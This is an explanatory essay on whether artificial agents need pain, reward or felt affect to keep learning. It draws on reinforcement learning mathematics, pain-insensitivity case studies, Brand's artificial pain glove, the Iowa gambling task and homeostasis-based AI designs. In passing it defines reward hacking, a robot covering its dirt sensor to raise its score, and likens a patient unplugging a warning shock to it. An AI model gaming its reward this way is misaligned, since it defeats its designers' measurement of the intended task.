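# Do artificial agents need something like pain and pleasure to keep learning and improving?

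## What pain, reward and open-ended improvement mean here

Animals learn a lot from pain and pleasure. A child who burns a hand avoids the stove, and an animal that eats well returns to where it found the food. Artificial agents, meaning programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act on them, also learn from consequences, but they usually receive those consequences as a number, such as points in a game, a test score or a rating from a human judge. Researchers disagree about whether such a number can do everything that pain and pleasure do in animals. They disagree most about agents that are meant to understand the world and keep improving without a fixed end point.

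Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, hold that feeling is what allows an organism to choose and learn when its inborn habits fail. In their view, large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have nothing to lose, because a wrong answer doesn't affect the model's survival. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take nearly the opposite view. They treat affect and consciousness as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, and think an "uncaring" algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it reaches its goals effectively.

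The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever took a position between these in a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever compared human emotions to "some kind of a value function thing", roughly a built-in sense of how well things are going, but added that a learner without a value function can do everything a learner with one can, only more slowly. If the same is true of emotion, affect could be a large practical advantage without being necessary. Much of the disagreement is about whether affect is necessary or only useful, and a fair amount is about what the words mean.

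### Nociception, pain, valence and affect

*Nociception* is the detection of actual or threatened damage to the body. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), from a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain, defines *pain*, by contrast, as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. A person can therefore be in pain even when doctors find no injury. Activity in sensory neurons does not by itself establish that someone is in pain.

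The task force also dropped an older phrase about pain "described in terms of" damage, which seemed to require speech and so to exclude newborns and most animals. Machines raise the reverse difficulty, because a language model can describe pain fluently, but training on human text could easily explain those descriptions, as Solms and colleagues point out. A robot arm that pulls back when a pressure sensor passes its limit has something like nociception, but neither the sensor reading nor a spoken "ouch" would settle whether the arm feels pain.

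*Valence* is the positive or negative character of a state or signal. *Does Neutral Affect Exist?*, a paper on the psychology of emotion, distinguishes the valence of someone's appraisal of a situation from the valence of the resulting feeling. For example, a speaker may judge the situation before a talk to be dire, but their fear may still feel positive if it motivates them. A chess program that rates its position as lost makes an appraisal, but we can't infer from this how the position feels to the program, or whether it feels like anything.

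*Affect* is the broader term for states with valence. The review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses it for states that resemble human emotions and moods, whether or not the animal consciously experiences them, and keeps "feelings" for the conscious kind. For machines, *affect-like feedback* is an internal signal that marks the agent's own condition as good or bad and changes what the agent does or learns. Here too, the agent need not feel it. A battery gauge that no other part of the robot reads does not qualify, because it changes nothing. A game score usually does not qualify either, because it marks the state of the game, not the player's. In animals, the conditions that matter most are quantities such as temperature and energy, which must stay within a workable range. Keeping them there is called *homeostasis*. The human body, for instance, holds its core temperature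 at around 37 °C.

### Reward, value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A designer usually writes the *reward function*, the rule that turns events into rewards. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) cites a simulated mouse in a maze that received 1 for finding the goal, −1 for bumping into a wall, and −0.1 for every other move. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without doing what the designer meant it to measure, as a cleaning robot would if it covered its dirt sensor.

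Reward reflects only what has just happened. A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation, so a square one step from the maze's exit can have a high value even though standing on it earns nothing. In the conversation with Patel, Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. Without such an estimate, a system that takes thousands of steps to reach an answer learns nothing until someone grades it.

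Agents acquire these estimates by correcting them. The *prediction error* is the difference between the outcome the agent expected and the one it got, and the agent moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the outcome. That fraction is the learning rate. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 5 from some action, receives 8, and has a learning rate of 0.1:

new estimate = 5 + 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 5.3

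A second reward of 8 would give an error of 2.7 and an estimate of 5.57. The steps are small because a single outcome may depend heavily on luck.

Where consequences unfold over many steps, the comparison must also take in what the agent now expects from the situation it has reached. The usual formula for the error, written δ, is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the estimated value of the situation the agent left, V(s′) is the estimated value of the one it entered, and γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If an agent moves from a situation with an estimated value of 5 to one with an estimated value of 3, with no reward on the way and γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 3) − 5 = −2.3. The agent learns that the move was poor before it receives any penalty.

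Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow this error closely. Tomasik gives a good reason not to equate the error with pleasure. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, the burst comes at the cue, whereas most of the enjoyment comes with the eating. Learning from an outcome and liking it are therefore different processes, even in brains that do both. A machine that computes δ has a counterpart to the learning signal, but showing that it also has a counterpart to the enjoyment would take a further argument.

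### Why a negative number is not yet pain

It is natural to read the mouse's −1 as a punishment and its +1 as a treat. Tomasik shows that the sign cannot bear this weight. Take an agent whose life lasts a fixed number of steps, T, and add the same constant c to every reward it could receive. Its total becomes

(r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) + Tc

The extra Tc is the same whatever the agent does, so the ranking of its options does not change. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a reward of 0 or −1, and one plan totals −4 and another −7. Adding 2 to every reward makes the totals 16 and 13. The first plan still wins by 3, though every reward is now positive. The same holds if the agent runs forever with discounted rewards. If negative rewards were suffering and positive rewards were happiness, a designer could eliminate the suffering by adding a constant, without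 changing the agent's best behaviour. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, whom Tomasik quotes, argues that if an injured robot still yells for help after the shift, its pain does not seem to have gone away.

The argument fails when the agent can change how long an episode lasts. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the exit, a two-step route totals −2 and a five-step route totals −5, so the best agent leaves as quickly as it can. Adding 3 to each reward changes those totals to 4 and 10, so the best agent now stays in the maze as long as it can. The agent receives zero reward after the episode ends, so the sign of the reward determines whether continuing is better than stopping.

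Tomasik is unconvinced that pain is whatever an agent would give up existence to escape, because a person who knew the exact date of their death would still find pain and pleasure quite different.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can make that behaviour much harder to find. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks that never end and found that standard learning methods performed much worse after such a shift. A shift of c adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every situation, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 100 to every estimate. The learner has to estimate this large common offset accurately before it can detect the small differences between situations, which are all that matter for choosing. Subtracting the average reward removes the problem. The zero point therefore affects learning,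 but the difficulty is one of numerical accuracy and has no obvious connection with hurting.

If the sign of the signal does not separate pain from pleasure, something about how the signal works presumably does. Tomasik's more promising suggestion is the contrast between avoiding and seeking. Suppose the designers of Schubert's robot want it to look after its injuries but dislike punishment, so they give it pleasure for nursing a damaged leg. The robot would do best to injure itself so that it could enjoy the nursing. If they rewarded it for escaping injury instead, it would look for danger to escape from. Injury therefore has to be a condition that the agent gets away from and stays away from. But seeking one thing often amounts to avoiding another. For example, an agent that balances a pole could equally be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one.

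In a later essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik puts more weight on how brains happen to be built. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and Tomasik speculates that a brain may save energy by having separate systems for reward and punishment, both fairly inactive in ordinary moments. On this view, the difference between reward and punishment lies in how a system is organised and what its signals do, so anyone who attributes something like pain to a machine will have to examine both.

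### Improvement without a finish

*Open-ended learning* needs an equally careful definition, because a stream of new results is easy to produce and often worthless. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define it relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, strategies or proofs, and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that however much the observer has seen, some still later product will be harder to predict from that knowledge. Learnability means that having seen more of the earlier products makes any given product easier to predict.

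Television static fails the test of novelty because an observer soon learns that the picture is uniform noise and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching arbitrarily between unrelated channels, the picture becomes novel again but isn't learnable, since past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds its designs both surprising and instructive. A mouse cannot learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace engineering finds nothing new in them, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

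Their main real example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose successive versions kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that those players could learn from. AlphaGo had a definite objective, to win, so "no fixed final goal" means that no particular result counts as the finish. A system can meet that condition while pursuing a single unchanging score. Open-endedness may also run out. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained on billions of variations of tasks in a simulated world, stopped producing much that was new after about a month of training. The definition doesn't mention survival, valence or feeling inside the system, so whether open-ended learning depends on them remains an empirical question.

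One common way to pursue such learning is *evolutionary search*:

1. Make copies of an existing program, design or set of behaviours, with variations.
2. Test the copies.
3. Keep some of them as parents of the next round, and repeat.

Improvement by selection depends on copying as much as on testing. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* observes that companies vary and bankruptcy selects among them, but they improve very little this way because a successful company cannot copy itself faithfully.

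### Two arguments for affect, and three claims

Those who think agents need affect rely mainly on two arguments. One, made by Man, Damasio and Neven in *Need is All You Need* (2022), is that data become meaningful to a system when they bear on its own upkeep. Ma and Narayanan agree that symbols need *grounding*, a connection to the things they are about, but argue that consistent feedback from any external environment can provide it.

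The other argument concerns timing, because death accurately tests behaviour but an animal that dies can't learn from the result. Solms and colleagues describe animals caught in a burning building, where normal breathing no longer keeps their blood gases in balance. Some will do the right thing by chance and survive. An animal that registers its growing suffocation as bad can tell whether what it is doing helps and, if not, try something else "before it was too late".

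The argument from timing supports the need for an early warning. It doesn't settle whether the warning must also be conscious or how closely it must depend on the agent's own survival. These are three claims of increasing strength, and people often treat evidence for a weaker one as if it supported a stronger one.

The *evaluation claim* is that improvement needs some signal that separates better from worse. It would gain support if agents stopped improving when an experimenter scrambled their scores. A system that improved with no ranking anywhere in the process, including an engineer's choice of which version to keep, would refute it. A search that favours novelty would not, because it ranks results by how new they are. Few people reject this claim. Ma and Narayanan themselves hold that learning from experience requires a way to tell good states from bad.

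The *stake claim* says that signal must reflect the agent's own survival or working order. The best evidence for it would be a comparison of two learners that receive the same information and differ only in whether their own functioning depends on the outcome. If the dependent learner kept improving where the other stalled, the result would support the claim considerably. A learner that improved in an open-ended way with nothing at stake would be strong evidence against the claim, though it would not show that stakes are useless. What counts as a stake is debatable. Man and colleagues exclude simulated populations that a designer culls from outside, as well as systems whose designers merely label some arbitrary quantity "homeostatic" and tell the system to keep it in range. They require that an agent's actions be able to impair the machinery with which it learns and decides.

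The *feeling claim* adds that the agent must consciously feel the signal. An agent that does well with simulated needs does not favour this claim over the stake claim, because both predict that success. The feeling claim would gain support if learning broke down when only the feeling was missing and the signal still reached the learner with all its information. Sustained, open-ended improvement in something that does not feel would be evidence against it. But there is no agreed test for feeling in a machine, so a defender can always reply that the successful system felt something. Tomasik gives even simple reinforcement learners a very small but nonzero degree of moral importance, partly because sentience may come in degrees. People are easier to examine, since they can say what they feel, and illness or injury sometimes removes one part of the system and leaves the rest working.

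## People who feel no pain and patients who lost emotion

Some children are born unable to feel pain. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes one of them, a girl named Tanya. The surgeon Paul Brand examined her at a leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, when she was four. At about eighteen months, Tanya had bitten off the tip of a finger, and her mother found her drawing with the blood. Once she could walk, she stepped on nails and left them in. When she twisted an ankle, she didn't limp, so she twisted it again. Her nerves still registered pressure and temperature, and she felt a burn or a bite as a tingle, which she rather enjoyed. By the age of eleven, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

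Tanya could learn from consequences. She discovered that her parents would give in to whatever she wanted if she pretended to bite her finger. But she never learned to stop biting her fingers, because doing so had no bad effect that she noticed at the time and often got a dramatic reaction.

Other case reports show the same mixture of ordinary development and severe injuries. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy who walked at eight months and had normal comprehension at eighteen months, but hurt himself so often that he fractured his skull several times. The man in *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* could tell hot from cold, yet he often burned his fingers on his cigarettes, and by his thirties repeated small injuries had deformed his joints. Of the five people in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management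 of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, three had bitten off the tip of their tongue in childhood. Four of the five shared one mutation, so they are not really independent cases.

*Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many of these patients' wounds to curiosity. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern suggests that curiosity is dangerous without pain because few things are as novel or as hard to predict as the results of injuring yourself.

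Knowing about the danger gives people who feel no pain only limited protection. Brand learned of a Canadian student, Jane, who couldn't feel pain. Her neurologist considered her usually very careful, but when her car slid into an icy ditch, she tried to lift one of its wheels, heard a crack and felt nothing. She had broken her back. She later tore off the plaster cast because it made her hot, and the bone healed badly and eventually severed her spinal cord. She died at about twenty of a urinary infection whose warning signs she couldn't feel.

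Close supervision helps more. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* concerns a form of the condition in which people also sweat very little. In earlier observations, nearly 20% of patients died before the age of three, but outcomes have improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and constant supervision. Some of the danger comes from overheating, so the old death rate doesn't measure the effect of painlessness alone. Still, attentive adults seem able to provide some of the protection that pain gives other children.

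Leprosy and diabetes can deaden the nerves of adults who grew up with normal pain and know that fire burns. In New Guinea, Brand watched an old man with no fingers left reach into hot coals to fetch a yam that a woman had dropped. Brand came to believe that leprosy patients lost fingers and feet mainly through injuries they didn't notice, not because the disease rotted their flesh, as doctors had long assumed. Much of the damage came from ordinary pressure repeated thousands of times. People with healthy nerves shift their weight in response to small discomforts, but Brand's diabetic patients pounded the same part of the foot with every step.

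A little sensation could make a large difference. One leprosy patient, Pedro, had a single sensitive spot on his palm, about the size of a nickel. He tested coffee cups with it before picking them up, and he kept that hand undamaged for fifteen years. Inspection also helped. John Davidson, who ran a large diabetes clinic in Atlanta, hired a foot specialist and made every patient take off their shoes and socks at each visit. According to Brand and Yancey, this cut amputations among the clinic's patients by half. This simple before-and-after comparison suggests that regular inspection can partly replace lost sensation.

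### Feeling pain without minding it

In the patients above, the damage signal never arrives or arrives as a neutral tingle. People with *pain asymbolia* do report pain, but say it doesn't bother them. Surgeons have produced a similar state in patients with excruciating chronic pain by removing part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021) recount in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* that these patients say afterwards that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. People who have had a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes, describe intense pain in much the same way.

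According to a 1978 account quoted by Gwern, people given morphine before an injury feel no pain, while people given it afterwards often say the pain is as strong as ever but no longer bothers them. People can also have an unpleasant feeling that they don't recognize as pain. After a stroke, one German patient could not feel heat normally on one side of his body. When researchers applied enough heat to a spot on his affected arm, he grew agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in it, but he refused to call the feeling burning or even slight pain.

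The sensation of pain is separable from its unpleasantness, and the unpleasantness seems to provide most of the protection. Gwern says that people with asymbolia maim and even kill themselves, although they know that something hurts. These cases seem to support the feeling claim, that the signal must be consciously felt, but they don't settle it, because the patients lose two things together. They no longer find injury unpleasant, and injury no longer pushes them to act. Either loss could explain why they come to harm. Separating the two explanations would require a patient who no longer found injury unpleasant but still learned to avoid it as well as before.

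### Brand's artificial pain system

Brand tried to build the signal his patients lacked. With money from the US National Institutes of Health, his team at Carville worked with engineers at Louisiana State University on metal sensors whose electrical resistance changed under pressure. Each sensor was smaller than a shirt button, and the team put several into a glove and a sock. One engineer joked that healthy people would want the device too, because it would warn of danger without hurting.

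Choosing the sensors' threshold was difficult. Pressure that is harmless when someone grips a fork may be harmful when they grip broken glass, and pressure that does no harm once can injure a foot over thousands of steps. Living tissue adjusts its sensitivity. An inflamed finger, for example, becomes about ten times as sensitive to pain, which discourages its owner from using it. The sensors could not adjust. They also gave false alarms, cost about $450 each, and tended to fail after a few hundred uses. Patients soon worried more about protecting the sensors than about protecting themselves.

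The first version warned patients through a device like a hearing aid, which hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing sound at real danger. A patient turning a screwdriver too hard would hear the piercing sound, decide it was another false signal, and keep turning. Blinking lights failed for the same reason.

The team eventually concluded that the signal had to hurt. A graduate student built a battery-powered coil that gave a painful but harmless shock, and they taped it in the patient's armpit, a warm area where leprosy usually spares the nerves. Some volunteers dropped out, and those who stayed tended to see the shocks as punishment for breaking rules and resented them.

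Brand knew the project had failed when he watched Charles, one of the most conscientious volunteers, try to loosen a rusted bolt on a motorcycle engine. Charles leaned on the wrench, got a shock and jerked back. He studied the bolt for a moment, then reached under his arm and disconnected the wire. He forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire. Brand abandoned the project after five years and more than a million dollars.

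Brand concluded that pain has to be unpleasant and that the person must not be able to turn it off. His story supports the second point better than the first. Charles felt the shock as real, unpleasant pain in a part of his body with working nerves, but it didn't protect his hand. Felt pain is therefore not enough if the person can turn it off. It is harder to say whether felt pain is necessary, because Brand and Yancey describe no trial of a signal that patients could not ignore but did not feel as pain, such as a glove that stiffened and stopped the hand from closing. The patients also had good reason to distrust the alarms, and the evidence comes from a surgeon's memoir, with no comparison group.

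### A cost that planning cannot remove

Charles's decision makes sense as arithmetic. Suppose that loosening the bolt is worth 5 to him, the shock costs him 8, and the bother of unplugging the wire costs 1. His options are:

- stop: 0
- push on and take the shock: 5 − 8 = −3
- unplug the wire and push on: 5 − 1 = 4

A stronger shock would not change Charles's mind, because unplugging would still give 4 even if the shock's penalty were 80. The warning works only if unplugging is impossible or carries a penalty larger than the bolt's value. His choice is close to reward hacking, since he removed the penalty without reducing the danger.

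Gwern retells Brand's experiment and builds a theory of pain on it. We can usually put off hunger for a while, but pain keeps interrupting us. To explain why, Gwern considers Morsella's thought experiment about a mind in which the best available action always feels good, so that running across burning sand towards water would be pleasant. Gwern objects that the plan might be wrong, since the sand may be hotter than the runner expected or there may be no water. A creature that enjoyed whatever it had planned would get no sign of the mistake, and might run in circles until it was crippled.

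On this theory, pain is a running estimate of the condition of skin, muscles and joints, and it counts against every plan. People can accept pain when they expect a greater benefit, as when they get a vaccination or, in an extreme case, saw off a trapped hand. But they can't choose to stop feeling it, and if the expected benefit never comes, the continuing pain eventually changes their mind. Gwern treats this as one instance of a slow, reliable signal that constrains a fast but fallible learner.

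People who normally feel pain but have had it blocked give the theory some support. Before one game, a team doctor injected a strong painkiller into the badly injured ankle of Bob Gross, a professional basketball player. During the game, a bone in the ankle broke with a loud snap. Gross ran up and down the court twice more before he collapsed, and the injury ended his career early. He must have known that the ankle was in poor condition, but knowing this didn't stop him from running on it.

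Gwern accepts that some agents would not need pain that hurts. Neither a superintelligent planner that could take every possible injury into account nor an amoeba with no real choices to make would need it. The argument therefore applies to agents that plan, but do so badly enough to need correcting. It is also closer to the stake claim than to the feeling claim, because the penalty has to depend on the agent's own bodily condition.

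Gwern goes further and says that the motivation *is* the feeling of pain, so a pain that didn't motivate would not be pain. This is more a definition than a finding. By this definition, a robot with a damage penalty it couldn't delete would already be in pain whenever it was damaged. The definition also fits awkwardly with asymbolia, in which people call their sensation pain although it doesn't motivate them to act.

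In *Why it hurts*, Farnsworth and Elwood (2023) reach a related view from the study of animals. They argue that pain is useful to an animal that predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses among them. Such an animal has to compare very different things, such as a meal and a wound, on a common scale. Pain makes the wound count heavily against an action, but the animal can still choose to accept it. They argue that an animal that reacts by fixed rules has no use for pain, however complicated the rules are, because each rule already contains the response.

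Their best evidence is that animals do make such trade-offs. Hungrier goldfish spent more time in a feeding area where they received electric shocks, and stronger shocks made escape more likely. When experimenters shocked 123 hermit crabs inside their shells, 61 left. In other experiments, whether a crab left depended on whether there was a predator's odour in the water and on how good the shell was, which a simple reflex would not take into account.

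But a chess program also predicts the results of its possible moves and compares them on a single scale. Farnsworth and Elwood would answer that the program follows an algorithm, whereas the animal chooses freely as a whole organism. This difference may not be enough to support their argument. An engineer could imitate the predictive models, thresholds and hormone levels in their proposed mechanism, and they cite artificial learners that benefited from simulated emotions. Their step from the common currency to feeling depends on the philosophical claim that being in pain is simply what it is like for an organism's model of itself to be in a certain state. Anyone who accepts this claim should expect a robot with the right self-model to feel pain. Without it, the argument shows only that an animal that makes choices needs to weigh damage on the same scale as other outcomes.

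Kolodny and colleagues ask why pain hurts if information and motivation are both possible without feeling. A designer can give a self-driving car a reward function that makes it avoid danger, and the car seems able to do well without feeling anything. Their answer comes from the theory of *honest signalling* in biology. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden that only a strong bird can carry. They suggest that a brain also needs a hard-to-fake test of its rival plans, and that pain is the burden that makes the test reliable.

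They set this out as a version of an *actor-critic* learner, a common design in reinforcement learning in which one part, the actor, chooses what to do and another, the critic, judges how well it is going. In their version there are many actors, each standing for one course of action, and each has an account of confidence that it has built up from past results. The competition runs as follows:

1. In a painful situation, every actor that bids for control faces the same up-front cost.
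2. Actors with large balances can afford it, and the others tend to lose out.
3. The winning actor carries out its plan, and the outcome then adds to its balance or reduces it.

Suppose someone is holding a very hot cooking pot. The plan "put it back on the stove" has a balance of 10, the plan "drop it" has a balance of 4, and the pain takes away 6. Only the first plan has enough, so the person holds on. If the result is a bad burn, that plan's balance falls, and next time it may not have enough. The balance is separate from expected reward because it also reflects what carrying out the plan requires. Kolodny and colleagues predict that circuits linking the cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, carry such balances separately from reward prediction errors, and that pain reduces them. They present this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

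Asked whether felt pain works better than connecting the critic's evaluation directly to the suppression of the failed plan, they reply: "It isn't necessarily." Evolution may have arrived by chance at a kind of brain activity that happens to be felt, and then kept it. A programmer could implement their bidding scheme without deciding whether the program feels pain.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in *Phenomenal consciousness*, called consciousness "chronically unemployed" because, as far as anybody knew, unconscious processes could do the same work equally well. *The value of consciousness* proposes instead that good and bad feelings give a creature a rough guide to what is adaptive, so that it can seek sugar and avoid injury without understanding how either affects its survival. Such guidance would be useful, but a value function gives a program the same kind, and the program doesn't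 need to know why its designer chose the reward. The evidence on pain is fairly strong support for the claim that a fallible planner needs a penalty it can't argue away or switch off, but much weaker support for the claim that the penalty has to be felt.

### The Iowa gambling task

Brain damage can also affect emotion more broadly. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes these patients as having average intelligence and memory but making poor decisions in daily life, apparently because they don't weigh immediate gains against later consequences.

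Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When an experience goes well or badly, the body reacts, and the brain stores a link between the situation and the reaction. A similar situation later revives the link as a gut feeling, which steers the person before they have reasoned it through. *Unconscious knowledge* adds that, on Damasio's account, the brain often skips the bodily reaction and runs an "as-if" version of it internally. This matters for machines because it means a decision doesn't always require a fresh response from the body.

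The team tested the hypothesis with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They don't know how many draws they will get. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
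|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $50 each | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players and patients both preferred A and B at first, which pay more per card. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients did not. Skin conducts electricity better when people sweat slightly, a common sign of emotional arousal. The researchers found that this conductance changed in healthy players while they were choosing but stayed low in the patients. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues concluded in 1997 that "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does."

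In 2004 Maia and McClelland objected that the healthy players might have known which decks were good. The original experiment had asked players vague, open-ended questions about what they knew and felt. Maia and McClelland ran the game with two groups of 20 healthy people, asking one group the original questions and the other much more exact ones, such as how much each deck would win or lose on average. Players who got the exact questions knew a good deal about the decks early on, and their choices matched what they knew. If healthy players knew which decks were good, their choices are not evidence that an unconscious emotion was guiding them. Maia and McClelland tested no brain-damaged patients and took no skin measurements, so they offered a simpler explanation of the healthy players' choices but did not explain why the patients failed.

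The defenders replied that emotion can work alongside conscious knowledge. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly argues that critics wrongly assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the game somewhat weaker evidence than it first seemed. If players know which deck is better and also have a feeling about it, we can't tell from their choices which of the two guided them.

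Chiu and colleagues reanalysed Maia and McClelland's data and found a problem for both sides. Players took an average of 58.6 cards from the good decks with the original questions and 63.55 with the exact questions, which was not a statistically significant difference. But both groups took far more cards from deck B than from deck A (27.00 against 14.40 in the first group, and 21.95 against 14.50 in the second), although the two decks lose the same amount overall. Since losses are frequent in deck A and deck B has only one, players seemed to care more about how often they lost than about how much.

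The effect is large enough to explain most of the apparent foresight. Suppose players in the first group had merely disliked deck A, taken their 14.4 cards from it, and spread the other 85.6 evenly over B, C and D. They would have drawn about 57 cards from the good decks, slightly fewer than the 58.6 they actually drew. The second group did somewhat better than this and took significantly fewer cards from B than from D, possibly because the detailed questions directed their attention to B's rare, large loss. Chiu and colleagues conclude that a foresighted strategy probably doesn't exist under this kind of uncertainty. One game is too little evidence for that conclusion, but total draws from the good decks are clearly a poor measure of either gut feeling or knowledge.

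The patients' difficulty may still be real, since they made bad decisions in ordinary life too. But the game doesn't show that missing emotion caused it. Decks A and B look better at first, so a player has to give up an early preference to do well, and brain damage could directly impair the ability to do that. A weak skin response also doesn't show that a patient felt nothing.

### Emotion as a guide to value

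Ilya Sutskever recalled a similar patient in the 2025 conversation with Patel. After a stroke or an accident, the man no longer felt any emotion. He remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hardcoded. The man's difficulty choosing socks fits this idea quite well, since a person has no reason to stop deliberating if every option seems equally good.

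Sutskever also thought that emotions might be useful because they are simple. These crude guides, which people inherited largely from their mammal ancestors, still work in a very different world, although hunger works badly where food is abundant. Patel asked whether a language model might learn something equivalent to emotions from its initial training on huge amounts of text. Sutskever thought this was possible but not obvious.

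The case has the same weakness as the evidence from the Iowa patients. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that the injury damaged thinking as well as emotion. The post also questions whether emotion and thought are as separate as the story assumes, since an intuition that something is true seems to involve both.

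A more basic reply is that programs routinely learn value functions without anything that looks like emotion. For example, a learner with no body or gut feeling could play the gambling task using a spreadsheet with one estimate for each deck. Each estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each result from that deck. After eight cards from deck B, its estimate is about 57. The ninth card brings a net loss of $1,150, and the estimate falls to about −64. After ten cards from each deck, the estimate is about −47 for B and 8 for D, so the learner now rates D above B.

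The same learner can also overvalue deck B, somewhat as people do. If it kept sampling B, five more wins would lift B's estimate above D's again, because each new card reduces the weight of the large loss. An emotion that kept the loss vivid might help, but so would a smaller learning rate or a record of the worst result so far. This fits Sutskever's concession that a value function only speeds up learning. The human cases suggest that people get a workable value function through emotion, but machines could still get one in some other way.

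Psychologists have also tested whether healthy people can learn from rewards without being aware of the cues that predict them. Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) flashed symbols between masking images so that volunteers could not consciously see them. After each symbol, the volunteers chose between a safe response and a risky one, and the symbol determined whether the risk won or lost them money. They gradually took the risk more often after the winning symbols. Skora and colleagues (2021) found no such learning with hidden symbols and concluded that this kind of learning requires awareness.

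Even if the original result had held up, it would have been weak evidence for or against the claim about feeling. The experimenters hid the symbols but let the volunteers see what they had won or lost, and the volunteers presumably felt pleased or annoyed about it. The later failure to reproduce the result is equally hard to interpret, because people may be unable to attach a value to a symbol they never saw, however strongly they feel about the money.

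## A neural network that depends on what it classifies

Researchers can give a learning machine something to lose and see whether it learns better. They can't do the reverse with people, because taking away a person's stake in staying alive would change the rest of the person too. Antonio Damasio, whose team used the Iowa gambling task to study gut feelings, ran such an experiment on a machine with the neuroscientist Kingson Man and the Google researcher Hartmut Neven. Their 2022 experiment put into practice an argument that Man and Damasio had made in 2019.

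### The argument from upkeep

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that this definition leaves open whose goals they are. The designers of a Go program, for example, chose its goal of winning. Man and Damasio think an agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overriding goal of preserving itself, as living things do.

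The same idea gives them an account of grounding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain, looking up a word leads only to more unfamiliar shapes, and never to the thing that the word picks out. A camera would help, because it could connect the word for "fire" with flickering orange light. But a machine with a camera would still have no reason of its own to treat fire differently from wallpaper. On the view that Man and Damasio defend, upkeep supplies the reason:

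1. A living thing dies if homeostasis fails.
2. Events in the world help to keep its internal conditions in range or push them out of it.
3. An organism that senses both the event and the change in its own condition can learn which events help it and which harm it.
4. The event then means something to the organism itself, whether or not anyone else interprets it.

The second step requires a world that can do damage. In Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Tom Siegfried explains that a robot has no use for such signals while people keep it powered, connected and at a comfortable temperature. Man and Damasio therefore proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it. They expected such a robot to find its own ways of staying intact, with goals "organically discovered, rather than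 being extrinsically designed." They also expected it to have an equivalent of feelings and to cope with a wider range of environments.

The first three steps are ordinary biology, but people disagree about the fourth. Most of us understand the sentence "Neptune has rings", although Neptune's rings have never helped or harmed anyone. A defender could reply that we understand it with concepts such as "ring" and "far away", which we first learned by handling things that did matter to us. That is plausible for people, but the defender must then accept that meaning can depend on bodily experience only indirectly. We then need to know whether a machine without a body could also get meaning indirectly, from a person's bodily experience.

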